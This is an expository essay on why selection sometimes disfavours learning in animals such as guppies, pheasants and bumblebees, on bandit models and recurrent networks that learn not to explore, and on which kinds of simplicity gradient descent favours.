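Some insects may give up much less for cognition. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps bred for fast associative learning. They lived as long as unselected wasps, had as much fat and produced as many offspring. But once selection stopped, their learning gradually declined toward its original level. This suggests that fast learning has a small disadvantage that the direct measurements missed.

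Learning can also decline when an animal has less use for it. Male fruit flies normally fight rivals for females, but Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced them into monogamy. After a few dozen generations, the flies were worse at learning, according to The New York Times (2014).

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding animals for learning doesn't show how their brains change, so another group bred guppies for brain size itself. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. They started with three populations of 75 pairs. They let each pair breed first, because they had to kill the fish to weigh their brains. They then measured how far each parent's brain was above or below the size expected for its body. The offspring of the top fifth of pairs founded a large-brained line, and those of the bottom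 fifth founded a small-brained one. After two generations of selection, relative brain size differed by 9% between the lines, but body size did not differ.

The first test of the fish's abilities used cards with either two or four symbols. Each female found food beside one of the numbers, and the researchers later put up the cards without food and noted which one she swam to first. Large-brained females did better, but the large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend the test result against Healy and Rowe, who suggested that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier or have preferred one number from the start. They reply that all the fish ate every day, and that untrained fish from the same lines had no significant preference. The second reply is not conclusive, because a test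 can easily miss a weak preference.

Larger-brained animals also did better in some other tests, but not all. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was a female. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* found that large-brained females were no more likely to adopt an efficient strategy when a color rule was reversed ten times.

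Whether a larger brain helps a guppy survive depends on the dangers it faces. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies alone in safe tanks with almost unlimited food. Large-brained fish lived an average of 1,044 days, while small-brained fish lived 1,274 days, or 22% longer. For the 2015 study, Kotrschal and colleagues instead put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams and, after some weeks, added a pike cichlid, a predatory fish. Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females had survived, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. For males, the figures were 38% and 40%, which did not differ significantly. Large-brained males are more colorful, which may make them easier to see and cancel any advantage.

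Where a predator eats half the population in three months, few guppies live long enough for early aging to harm them much. But the fish in the streams got plenty of food every day, so a brain that needs more energy was unlikely to be a disadvantage there. The researchers also compared survival rather than the number of offspring.

### Does a larger brain require a smaller gut?

The smaller guts of the large-brained guppies fit the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 to explain human evolution. The human brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, as *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* explains. It is three times the size of a chimpanzee's brain, yet the two species use similar amounts of energy at rest for each kilogram of body weight. Something else in the human body must therefore use less. One can write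 the energy that a body uses at rest as

$$B = c_{\text{brain}}\,m_{\text{brain}} + c_{\text{gut}}\,m_{\text{gut}} + R$$

where $m$ is the mass of each organ, $c$ is the energy that each gram of it uses, and $R$ is the energy that the rest of the body uses. If $B$, $R$ and the costs per gram stay the same, a larger brain requires a smaller gut. Aiello and Wheeler thought that our ancestors could afford a smaller gut because they had begun to eat better food. But an animal could also save energy in another organ, which lowers $R$, or take in more energy, which raises $B$. The broader *expensive brain hypothesis* allows for higher intake as well.

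Some comparisons between species support the original version. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) found in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* that cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika with larger brains have smaller guts. But a comparison of the brains and other organs of 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates, called the trade-off into question. The more general claim that larger brains need more energy has better support. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that two groups of rodents had smaller brains high in the mountains than at lower elevations, possibly because their bodies have more trouble supplying a large brain with oxygen and fuel there.

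Aiello was wary of applying the guppy result to other animals and told National Geographic that she would like to see similar research in mammals such as mice (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*). In *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) studied mice bred for a high or low basal metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses at rest. The high-rate mice had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but not significantly larger brains. They still learned faster which bottle held sugar water and which held bitter quinine. Connections between neurons in their hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, also strengthened more after electrical stimulation.

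Goncerzewicz and colleagues conclude that better cognition does not have to begin with a smaller gut. This seems right for learning, but the experiment is a weak test of a trade-off between brain and gut, because the brains did not grow and there was no extra tissue to support. The experiment does show that an animal can learn better without a larger brain, so brain size is only a rough guide to the resources learning requires.

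### Pheasants and bumblebees

A study of pheasants suggests that flexibility can be dangerous even when food is plentiful. For *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues raised chicks and trained them to find mealworms in small covered wells. In 2014 the worms were in the wells farthest from the door, and in 2015 they were in wells with a blue border. The researchers then reversed the rule and measured how much each bird improved. At ten weeks they released the birds on a farm with well-stocked feeders and predators, probably mostly foxes. Sixty days later, 76 of the 154 birds were alive. The survivors had been about 30% slower to learn the reversed rule than the birds that died.

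The result is less solid than the paper's title suggests. The effect was similar in both years, but when the years were analyzed separately, it was significant only in 2014. The score is also hard to interpret. It was the share of correct choices among a bird's last 15 minus the share among its first 15, so a bird that had learned the old rule firmly would make more mistakes at the start of the reversal and have more room to improve. Birds that learned the first rule quickly survived better than slow learners if they were heavy, but worse if they were light.

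Madden and colleagues doubt that energy was the reason, since fast learners were not lighter at release and no bird had clearly starved. They suggest that where feeders always hold food, a bird does best by staying with one and learning the nearby hiding places, while a more flexible bird moves around and meets more predators. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that flexible birds moved around more or that doing so put them at risk. Fast reversers had been slightly more exploratory as chicks, but exploratory chicks were no more likely to die, and fast reversers did not visit more feeders.

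In bumblebees, the drawback of fast learning is more likely to be the energy it uses. In *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees is negatively correlated with lifetime resource collection*, Evans, Smith and Raine (2017) tested how quickly 85 workers learned to associate a color with a reward, then fitted them with radio tags and let them forage outdoors. The 49 bees that became regular foragers made 4,619 trips. Fast and slow learners collected nectar and pollen at similar rates and made about as many trips per day, but the fast learners foraged for fewer days and so brought back less in total.

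Evans and colleagues suggest that the neural tissue used in learning leaves less energy for staying alive. But they did not measure energy use, and some of the bees may have met predators or had accidents. Some support comes from honeybees kept in a laboratory without predators, where the better learners survived less well when researchers withheld food. Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka had found the reverse in an earlier bumblebee study, in which slow-learning colonies brought back 40% less nectar. They tested learning in some bees and then observed foraging in others from the same colonies, so the link between the two is less direct. Their colonies also foraged in a city, where fast learning may have been more useful.

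### A brain that shrinks for the winter

The common shrew is a small predator that burns energy exceptionally fast and does not hibernate. Its brain shrinks in autumn and partly or fully regrows in spring, a cycle called Dehnel's phenomenon. *Fifty years of data show the effects of climate on overall skull size* reports that the brain loses 21% of its mass on average. *Seasonal and comparative evidence of adaptive gene expression in mammalian brain size plasticity* reports losses of up to 26% of brain mass and up to 18% of body mass. If brain mass scales with body mass to the power of 2/3, as the encephalization quotient assumes, a body 18% lighter would have a brain only 12% smaller, so the loss of body mass would explain only part of the brain's shrinkage.

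The shrew's brain probably shrinks because a smaller brain helps it get through a winter with little food. The shrinkage begins before winter, so starvation does not cause it, and its extent varies with temperature and region. White-toothed shrews need much less energy and can save energy by entering torpor, a state in which the body slows down. *Geographic patterns in seasonal changes of body mass, skull, and brain size of common shrews* notes that biologists have never found the full phenomenon in them. However, one species in captivity had a slightly thinner cortex in winter. Shrinkage probably impairs cognition, since Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) reports that cognitive performance falls along with brain size in the shrews whose brains shrink.

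### Why field studies often find the opposite

Most studies that compare individuals find that better learners fare better, and Madden and colleagues list several. Ant colonies collected more food if their foragers learned routes faster, and male striped mice that escaped quickly from mazes were more likely to survive until the breeding season. Female Australian magpies that did better on four tasks had greater reproductive success. Before the pheasant study, Madden and colleagues knew of only one negative result, in song sparrows. They suspect, though, that researchers who expect cognition to be useful are less likely to look for negative results or publish them.

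Breeding experiments find trade-offs between learning and other traits much more often than studies of wild animals do. Both kinds of study can be right, because wild animals differ in health and food supply. A healthy, well-fed animal may learn faster and also live longer, which would hide a trade-off between the two. Breeding experiments raise all the lines on the same food and compare their averages, so a trade-off is easier to see. Even then, a decline in one trait may not lower an animal's overall success. Male roundworms bred for their ability to learn smells were less active and survived less well, but they fathered more offspring.

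### Which cause of loss fits each case

Avoiding danger counts as direct selection just as saving energy does, because it would help an animal even if nothing else about it changed.

| Animals | Best-supported cause of loss | Reason, and main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies bred for long life or on poor food | Selection for something learning competes with | Learning declined though the experimenters did not select against it; if the link is energy, this is also direct selection |
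| Guppies | Direct selection, where food is short or predators are few | Small-brained lines lived longer and had more offspring; the lifespan study did not measure metabolic rate |
| Parasitoid wasps | Weak direct selection | Learning slipped back once selection stopped; the cost itself did not show up |
| Shrews | Direct selection | The brain shrinks before winter and regrows when food returns; the benefit is an inference from timing and comparisons |
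| Pheasants | Direct selection, through behavior | Slow reversers survived better with plenty of food; selection may have acted on a related trait |
| Bumblebees | Direct selection, probably through energy | Fast learners foraged for fewer days; the cause of death is unknown |
| Monogamous fruit flies | Relaxed selection, perhaps with direct selection | Males had less use for learning; the decline was fast |

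Relaxed selection has the weakest support, but experiments this short are unlikely to detect it. Harmful mutations usually take far more than a few dozen generations to accumulate, as the California ground squirrels' lasting fear of snakes suggests. The quick decline in the monogamous flies therefore hints that learning had always had some disadvantage for them, although chance changes in a small laboratory population can also be fast.

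## When does it pay to learn rather than follow a fixed rule?

Even if the ability to learn required no extra resources to develop or maintain, learning could still be worse for an animal than following a fixed rule. A learner has to try things before it knows which are good, and it may draw the wrong lesson from what happens. Whether learning is worthwhile depends on how the environment varies and how long the animal has left to use what it learns.

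### Change between lifetimes and within them

Learning doesn't help an animal if its environment changes so fast that every lesson is out of date before the animal can use it. Biologists often say that learning is useful in a changing environment, but that claim needs qualifying. In *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991), the behavioral ecologist David Stephens qualified it by separating change between generations from change within a lifetime.

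Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on two kinds of fruit, only one of which is good for its larvae. If the same fruit is good in every generation, selection can build in a preference for it, and learning adds nothing. If the good fruit changes from hour to hour, experience is useless. Learning helps when the good fruit differs between generations but stays the same during one fly's life. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarizes Stephens's conclusion the same way.

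Two probabilities make the argument more precise. Let $f$ be the chance that orange is the better fruit in any given generation, and suppose that it is at least one half. Let $r$ be the chance that a fly's early experience points to the better fruit. A fly that always chooses orange is right with probability $f$, while a fly that follows its experience is right with probability $r$. A cleverer fly could take both into account, but the two only conflict when experience favors pineapple. In that case the odds of orange against pineapple are

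$$f(1-r) : (1-f)\,r$$

and orange is still the better bet whenever $f$ is greater than $r$. So the fly should follow its experience if $r > f$ and ignore it otherwise. For example, if $f$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.7, the fly that learns chooses correctly 70% of the time and the fly that never learns 80% of the time. This is so even though the environment does change and experience is informative. (The calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally bad.)

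Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this idea on fruit flies. They called the two quantities the fixity of the best action and the reliability of experience, and varied both over 30 generations. Aimee Dunlap's dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that the two together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) reports that some of the environments selected against learning, which is a stronger result than learning failing to evolve. Selection can therefore reduce flexibility for reasons other than the energy that neural tissue uses, because a fly that acts on misleading experience lays its eggs in the wrong place.

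In artificial selection, a breeder picks out the animals with the trait of interest. In experimental evolution, the experimenters design an environment and let it determine which animals do well. Burnham and colleagues explain how to do this with fly eggs, without measuring whether any particular fly learned. In their hypothetical example, flies lay 126 eggs on one surface and 138 on another, and the experimenters want the second surface to be twice as good. They keep 12.44% of the eggs from the first surface and 24.88% from the second, which gives 50 eggs in total. Keeping half the eggs from the first and all of those from the second would preserve the same ratio, but some populations would then start the next generation more crowded than others, and crowding affects flies.

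Selection can also adjust what an animal learns about, so whether an environment favors learning depends on the cue. In another experiment in Dunlap-Lehtilä's dissertation, flies evolved for 40 generations in environments where either smells or colors were reliable. The flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colors, and the reverse happened where colors were reliable.

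Learning can also change how quickly innate behavior evolves, so learned and innate behavior are not simply alternatives. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, studied flies in a constant environment, where the same choice was always right. The opportunity to learn sped up the evolution of one innate preference and slowed that of another.

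Direct tests like these are still rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a broad consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but also find that the meaning of "change" differs quite a lot between models. Comparing living species doesn't settle much either, since it requires assumptions about past environments that nobody can check.

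### A bandit with one safe arm

Experiments with flies can cover only a limited number of generations and environments. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies the same question using mathematics and neural networks. Its main example is a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. A player has several arms to pull, doesn't know how well each one pays, and has to divide a limited number of pulls between learning which arms pay well and collecting the rewards.

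In their version, the agent has two arms and $T$ pulls, which make up its lifetime. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random amount $r$ around an average $\mu$, which stays the same throughout a life but differs from one life to the next:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_l^2)$$

The mean $\mu$ comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and each reward from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The risky arm is therefore bad on average, but in some lives it is the better one. The spread $\sigma_p$ describes how much lives differ, so it is a simple analogue of the task diversity that matters in transformers. The noise $\sigma_l$ determines how many pulls the agent needs to learn $\mu$.

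The obvious fixed rule is to pull the safe arm every time and earn 0. A learner instead pulls the risky arm $n$ times, forms an estimate $\hat\mu$ of its average, and then uses whichever arm looks better for the rest of its life. Lange and Sprekeler give the best number of exploratory pulls as

$$n^\star = \arg\max_n \left[-n + \mathbb{E}_{\mu,r}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]\right]$$

The term $-n$ is the expected reward from the $n$ exploratory pulls, which yield −1 each on average. The other term is the expected reward from the remaining $T-n$ pulls. Each of these yields $\mu$ on average if the agent chooses the risky arm, which it does only if its estimate is above 0. If the best $n$ is 0, the agent should not learn.

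The estimate is a weighted average of what the agent could assume at birth, −1, and the average reward it has seen, $\bar r$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2}$$

This is above 0 only if $\bar r$ is greater than $\sigma_l^2/(n\sigma_p^2)$. If both standard deviations are 1, the reward from a single pull has to be more than 1 to change the agent's choice, while the average reward from ten pulls only has to be more than 0.1.

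The simplest case has no noise, so one pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. That pull costs 1 on average. After it, each remaining pull is worth $\mu$ if $\mu$ is positive and 0 otherwise, since the agent can always go back to the safe arm. Exploring therefore pays if

$$(T-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)] > 1$$

When $\sigma_p$ is 1, the risky arm is the better one in about 16% of lives, and in those lives it yields about 0.53 per pull. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected gain of 0.083 per remaining pull. The agent needs slightly more than 12 further pulls to recover the reward of 1 it gave up by exploring, so exploring is worthwhile from a lifetime of about 14 pulls.

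When $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, the risky arm is better in only 2.3% of lives, and in those lives it yields an average of 0.19 per pull. The expected gain falls to 0.0042 per remaining pull, so exploring is worthwhile only if a life lasts at least about 237 pulls. Halving the variation among lives makes the necessary lifetime about 17 times as long. An agent that lives for 100 pulls should learn in the first environment and follow the fixed rule in the second, even though a single pull reveals which arm is better in both.

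### When learning would take too long

With noise, a single pull is no longer enough to reveal $\mu$, and the necessary lifetime can become very long. The table shows the shortest lifetime at which some number of exploratory pulls is worth its expected price:

| Spread between lives, $\sigma_p$ | No noise | $\sigma_l = 1$ | $\sigma_l = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 pulls | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 14 | 41 | 164 |
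| 0.5 | 237 | about 7,800 | about 31,000 |

These figures assume, as Lange and Sprekeler do, that the agent fixes its number of exploratory pulls in advance, which somewhat understates the value of learning. For example, with $\sigma_p = 1$ and $\sigma_l = 2$, the table lists a lifetime of 100 as too short for learning to beat the fixed rule. But an agent that makes one pull, and keeps exploring only if the result is encouraging, does slightly better than the fixed rule on average. The true boundary for noisy rewards therefore lies at shorter lifetimes than the formula gives, though a boundary still exists.

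A fixed rule can also be best where adapting would help a great deal, if the agent can't learn soon enough to benefit. Suppose the spread and noise stay the same, but the lifetime is only 40 pulls. An agent told the value of $\mu$ at birth would earn 3.3 more per life on average, and 21 more in the 16% of lives where the risky arm is better. Without noise, an agent that wasn't told could get most of that benefit from one exploratory pull, with an average gain of 2.2 after accounting for that pull. With the noise, one exploratory pull provides so little information that exploring loses 0.92 on average, and four pulls lose 3.1. Even an agent that can give up early does better not to start exploring.

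Lange and Sprekeler conclude that animals and machines should hard-code behaviors that always work and those that are too complex to learn in a reasonable time. If a difficult skill is the same in every life, selection can produce animals that have it from birth. In the bandit, however, the right answer differs between lives, so no fixed rule can always be right. The best rule is just a good bet, and it leaves the agent on the wrong arm in 16% of its lives. An animal that behaves rigidly even though its environment varies may therefore be doing as well as it can with the time it has.

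### Networks that learn not to learn

To test whether gradient descent would find these strategies by itself, Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on bandits with many combinations of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. At each step a network received its last action, its last reward and the time. Gradient descent adjusted the weights between lives, over 30,000 training episodes. The weights stayed fixed within a life, so a network could learn about its bandit only through changes in its memory. Gradient descent serves as the base optimizer here, as evolution does in nature, and it can produce either a network that learns or one that ignores its rewards.

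To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits whose risky arm always had an average of −1, and counted how often each network pulled it. The results closely matched the theory. Networks trained with a large spread and little noise explored and learned, while those trained with a small spread or a lot of noise took the safe arm. With longer lifetimes, networks learned under harder conditions, as the formula predicts.

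Near the boundary, the outcome depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on the same task, under conditions where learning was slightly better in theory. The networks differed only in their random starting point, yet they split into two groups. One never chose the risky arm, and the other explored it to varying degrees. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted much the same strategy.

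The formula suggests why there are two groups rather than a range of compromises. With $\sigma_p = 1$, $\sigma_l = 2$ and a lifetime of 200, five exploratory pulls gain 1.05 on average, but a single one loses 0.61. A little exploration is worse than none because the agent gives up reward for information that is too poor to use. Gradient descent improves a strategy in small steps, so a network that starts to explore less can easily end up at zero exploration and stay there. This is a real danger early in training, because a network that can't yet use its experience will mostly find that the risky arm is bad. Lange and Sprekeler gave the networks a bonus for behaving randomly, gradually withdrew it, and found this important for training them at all.

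In the cases above, training ended in a fixed rule because the rule was the best strategy available. Here, some networks ended up with a fixed rule even though learning would have scored higher. The task they had trained on could not be used to tell them from the networks that learned, so the average of many such networks would describe none of them well.

Lange and Sprekeler also tracked the memory of one network that learned and one that followed a fixed rule. The learner's memory settled into one of two states, depending on which arm was better. The other network's memory seemed to settle into a single state, and the network chose the safe arm even when the risky one would have given more reward. Networks of the same design learned well after training under other conditions, so the design did not prevent learning.

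### Three rewards in a grid

In a bandit task there is only one thing to find out, so Lange and Sprekeler also trained networks to move around a small grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest reward was in the same place in every life. The medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest in any of 11, along the far edges. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner and could set out again. It couldn't see the rewards, so it could find them only by walking into them.

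Networks trained for short lives repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Those trained for somewhat longer lives explored the possible locations of the medium reward, and those trained for the longest lives looked for the large one. The available time therefore affects how much a network explores as well as whether it explores at all, and a network can learn about the medium reward without looking for the large one.

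Once the more adaptive networks had found the large reward, they took a shorter path to it. When too little time remained for another trip, they went to the small reward instead. They adapted much less well to changes in the length of life. Networks did worse when the test lifetime differed from the one in training, whether it was longer or shorter, and the loss grew with the difference. A network could thus adapt to where a reward was and still search for a fixed length of time.

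Lange and Sprekeler point out that training a robot's controller in simulation with short lifetimes pushes it toward rules that explore too little to discover the best behavior. Engineers may choose short lifetimes because they want the controller to adapt quickly to a real robot, before it breaks something.

### What if mistakes during learning are free?

In the bandit and the grid, every reward counts, including the poor ones the agent gets while exploring. The argument for fixed rules is much weaker when rewards during learning don't count. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution in networks that each learned a task by gradient descent. Only a network's performance after learning determined whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited the weights their parent had before learning, with small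 random changes, so no learned skill passed directly to the next generation.

One task was to learn which attributes belong to which items, such as different plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at this before training than the first generation had been, but they needed only 148 passes of training to reach the required standard, compared with 1,597 for networks without this evolutionary history. In another task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps before any further learning. Untrained networks managed about 7, and networks that evolution or gradient descent had optimized directly for the task managed all 1,000.

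The item task was the same in every generation, so by Stephens's reasoning, selection should have built in the answer. It didn't, probably because a network that started with the answer had little advantage over one that learned it before the test. The result is tentative, though. The assessment the journal eLife published with the paper calls the study useful but the evidence incomplete, and says it is unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones.

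### Limits of the model

In real animals, the ability to learn also uses energy or weakens other traits. The bandit leaves this out and counts only the reward lost to exploratory pulls. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for the ability to learn would make the lifetimes in the table longer. On the other hand, real animals don't always have to give up rewards to get information. A fly may smell that a fruit is bad without laying eggs on it, and many animals can learn by watching others make mistakes.

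The bandit also never changes during a life, so it covers only one of the two kinds of change that Stephens distinguished. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing environment, the time over which conditions stay similar would matter in the way that the length of a life does here. A life of 1,000 pulls in which $\mu$ changed every 20 pulls would then be more like fifty short lives than one long one. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

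The model is about learning, which is the most important limit on what it can show about general-purpose search. An agent with two arms only has to compare an estimate with 0, so it has nothing to search through. The grid leaves more room for search, and Lange and Sprekeler see "clear hallmarks of model-based behavior" there, meaning that the networks seemed to use an internal picture of their surroundings. But the evidence is mostly how the agents moved. A network could have stored the response "little time left, so go to the near reward" without comparing any plans, much like the maze agent with a stored route.

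Exploring means giving up rewards, but an agent that already knows its surroundings can search through possible actions internally, using only time and computation. If the base optimizer doesn't penalize the use of either, a short life is no reason to avoid search, and it may even be a reason to plan carefully before the first move.

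## What kind of simplicity does gradient descent favor?

Many different networks can fit the same training data equally well, but gradient descent finds some kinds far more often than others. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones fit the data as well or better. Whether this bias favors search or heuristics should depend on which counts as simpler, but a solution can be simple in one sense and complex in another.

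### Birds and backgrounds

If most of the waterbirds in a set of training photographs have water behind them, a network can do well at sorting waterbirds from land birds by using the background instead of the bird. It will then fail on a duck standing in a field. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, from a dataset by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, to introduce *shortcut learning*. A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on a feature that predicts the answer in training but not reliably elsewhere.

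Researchers described many such cases around 2020, and *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reviews several of them. Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found that early in training a network behaves much like a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted inputs, and learns more complex functions later. Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found that networks relied more on easy features than on harder ones, even when the harder ones predicted the label better.

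Harshay Shah and colleagues reported an extreme version in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They trained networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features after training did not change the networks' accuracy, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The result held for several architectures.

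### Five meanings of "simple"

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on frequency, program length, the number of parameters a network needs and the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary. Five measures matter most for the comparison with search. Two rules that answer yes or no to a string of 20 bits illustrate how the measures differ. *Parity* answers yes if an odd number of the bits are 1. The other rule is a table with a randomly chosen answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings.

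| Measure | What it counts | Parity | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits needed to write the rule down, whatever it costs to run | About 64 (eight characters of code) | About a million |
| Parameter norm | The total size of the weights, such as the sum of their squares | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |
| Sensitivity | How many of the bits would change the answer if flipped, on average | 20 | About 10 |
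| Circuit size | AND, OR and NOT operations, each laid out separately | Under 100 | Tens of thousands |
| Running time | Steps that have to happen one after another | 5 rounds, if pairs of bits combine at the same time | One lookup |

Parity is much simpler than the table by description length and circuit size, but twice as complex by sensitivity. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, define sensitivity as

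$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\big(f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big)$$

where $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every term is 1.

Paren suspects that the measures of simplicity usually agree outside such carefully constructed functions. They tend to disagree on algorithms, though Paren may be right about bird photographs.

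### Which of them do networks favor?

The evidence is strongest for description length and sensitivity. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied how a network's weights determine the function it computes. Lai and Jin report that the more likely functions tended to have outputs that a standard compression method could shorten. Compression stands in for description length because no procedure can find the shortest program for every function. Peters and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network.

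Weight decay favors a small parameter norm by design, and it can even move a network from memorized answers to a general rule long after the network has fit its training data, which researchers call grokking. What a small norm amounts to depends on the architecture. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks, which can apply the same block of layers as often as they need. The weights had to be multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. For such networks,

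$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i \left|\frac{w_i}{\delta}\right|^{p} \;\sim\; \frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, and the minimum covers all sets of weights $w$ that make a network compute that function. With $p = 2$, the sum adds up the squares of the weights, measured in steps. If every weight is 0 or $\pm\delta$, the left side is just the number of nonzero weights. The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as the program gets longer.

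The proof turns a network into a program by listing the positions of its nonzero weights, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits per position when there are $n$ of them. It also turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of nonzero weights and having the network run it. A program of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 nonzero weights, ignoring the smaller terms. But the theorem describes the best possible weights, not the ones gradient descent finds. It also puts no limit on running time, so a program that runs for a billion steps counts as no more complex than one of the same length that stops at once.

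Most networks don't loop, including the residual networks that Jacot (2025) studied in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to the output of the layer before. Jacot related a weighted sum of the network's parameters to circuit size. If this sum is small, one can delete most of the connections with little effect on the output, and what remains amounts to a small circuit. The match is fairly loose, because minimizing the sum guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most the square of the smallest possible size, ignoring constant factors. A task that needs 1,000 operations might therefore get a circuit with a million. Jacot also doesn't prove that gradient descent would find even that circuit, leaving this to later work.

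None of these results shows a preference for short running times. An ordinary forward pass has a fixed length, so a method that could finish early gains nothing from doing so. Running time does limit what the network can compute.

### Architecture, parameterization or optimizer?

The bias could come from the architecture, which determines what functions a network can compute. It could also come from the parameterization, which is how weights map to functions, or from the optimizer. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a preference for simple functions that exists before training, so it can't come from the optimizer. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarizes related work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated which functions would result from drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit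 the data perfectly. Their estimate was a fairly good match for the functions that gradient descent finds.

If random weights that fit the data are typically as good as trained ones, the optimizer contributes little. Two groups tested whether they are and got opposite answers. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that one group had used at most 32 training examples and the other many more, so they tried sizes in between. Their networks had at least about 76,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and learned to recognize handwritten digits. Guessing weights until a network fit 600 images would take far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the networks that fit the training images perfectly had each level of accuracy on new images.

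With 30 training images, the typical fitting network in the basic design got 28.5% of new digits right, while the network trained by gradient descent got 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Pakman and colleagues emphasize that the gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5, but it shrank partly because less room for improvement remained. The typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, though, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. In both cases, the typical fitting network did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, which must be due to the architecture and parameterization, and gradient descent improved accuracy further.

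The simplicity bias that training adds depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster method that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon rescales each update so that it is equally strong in every direction. In a two-layer linear network that starts with small weights, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength $s$ in a time proportional to $1/s$, while a simplified Muon takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. With patterns of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent needs four times as long for the weak one, so it learns the strong one first. The simplified Muon learns both at the same speed, so it finishes the weak one in half the time it needs for the strong one. The parameterization also matters. A single linear layer can compute the same functions as the two-layer network, but with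 suitably standardized inputs, gradient descent would learn both patterns at the same rate.

They then gave each handwritten digit an extra pixel whose position also revealed the answer. Gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape, and Muon more on the pixel. Gradient descent did better on ordinary digits at first, but Muon did better once the researchers made the pixel brighter. These results fit poorly with the idea that gradient descent prefers short descriptions, because a rule about one pixel is much shorter than a rule about handwriting. At least in this experiment, gradient descent seems to learn features in order of how strongly they appear in the data.

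Another task in the same paper had a shared rule to discover. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and the network had to pass the answer to one of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. Gradient descent learned a solution that worked for all 49. The simplified Muon, which lacks gradient descent's simplicity bias, also fit the training data but did so by memorizing the 14 combinations.

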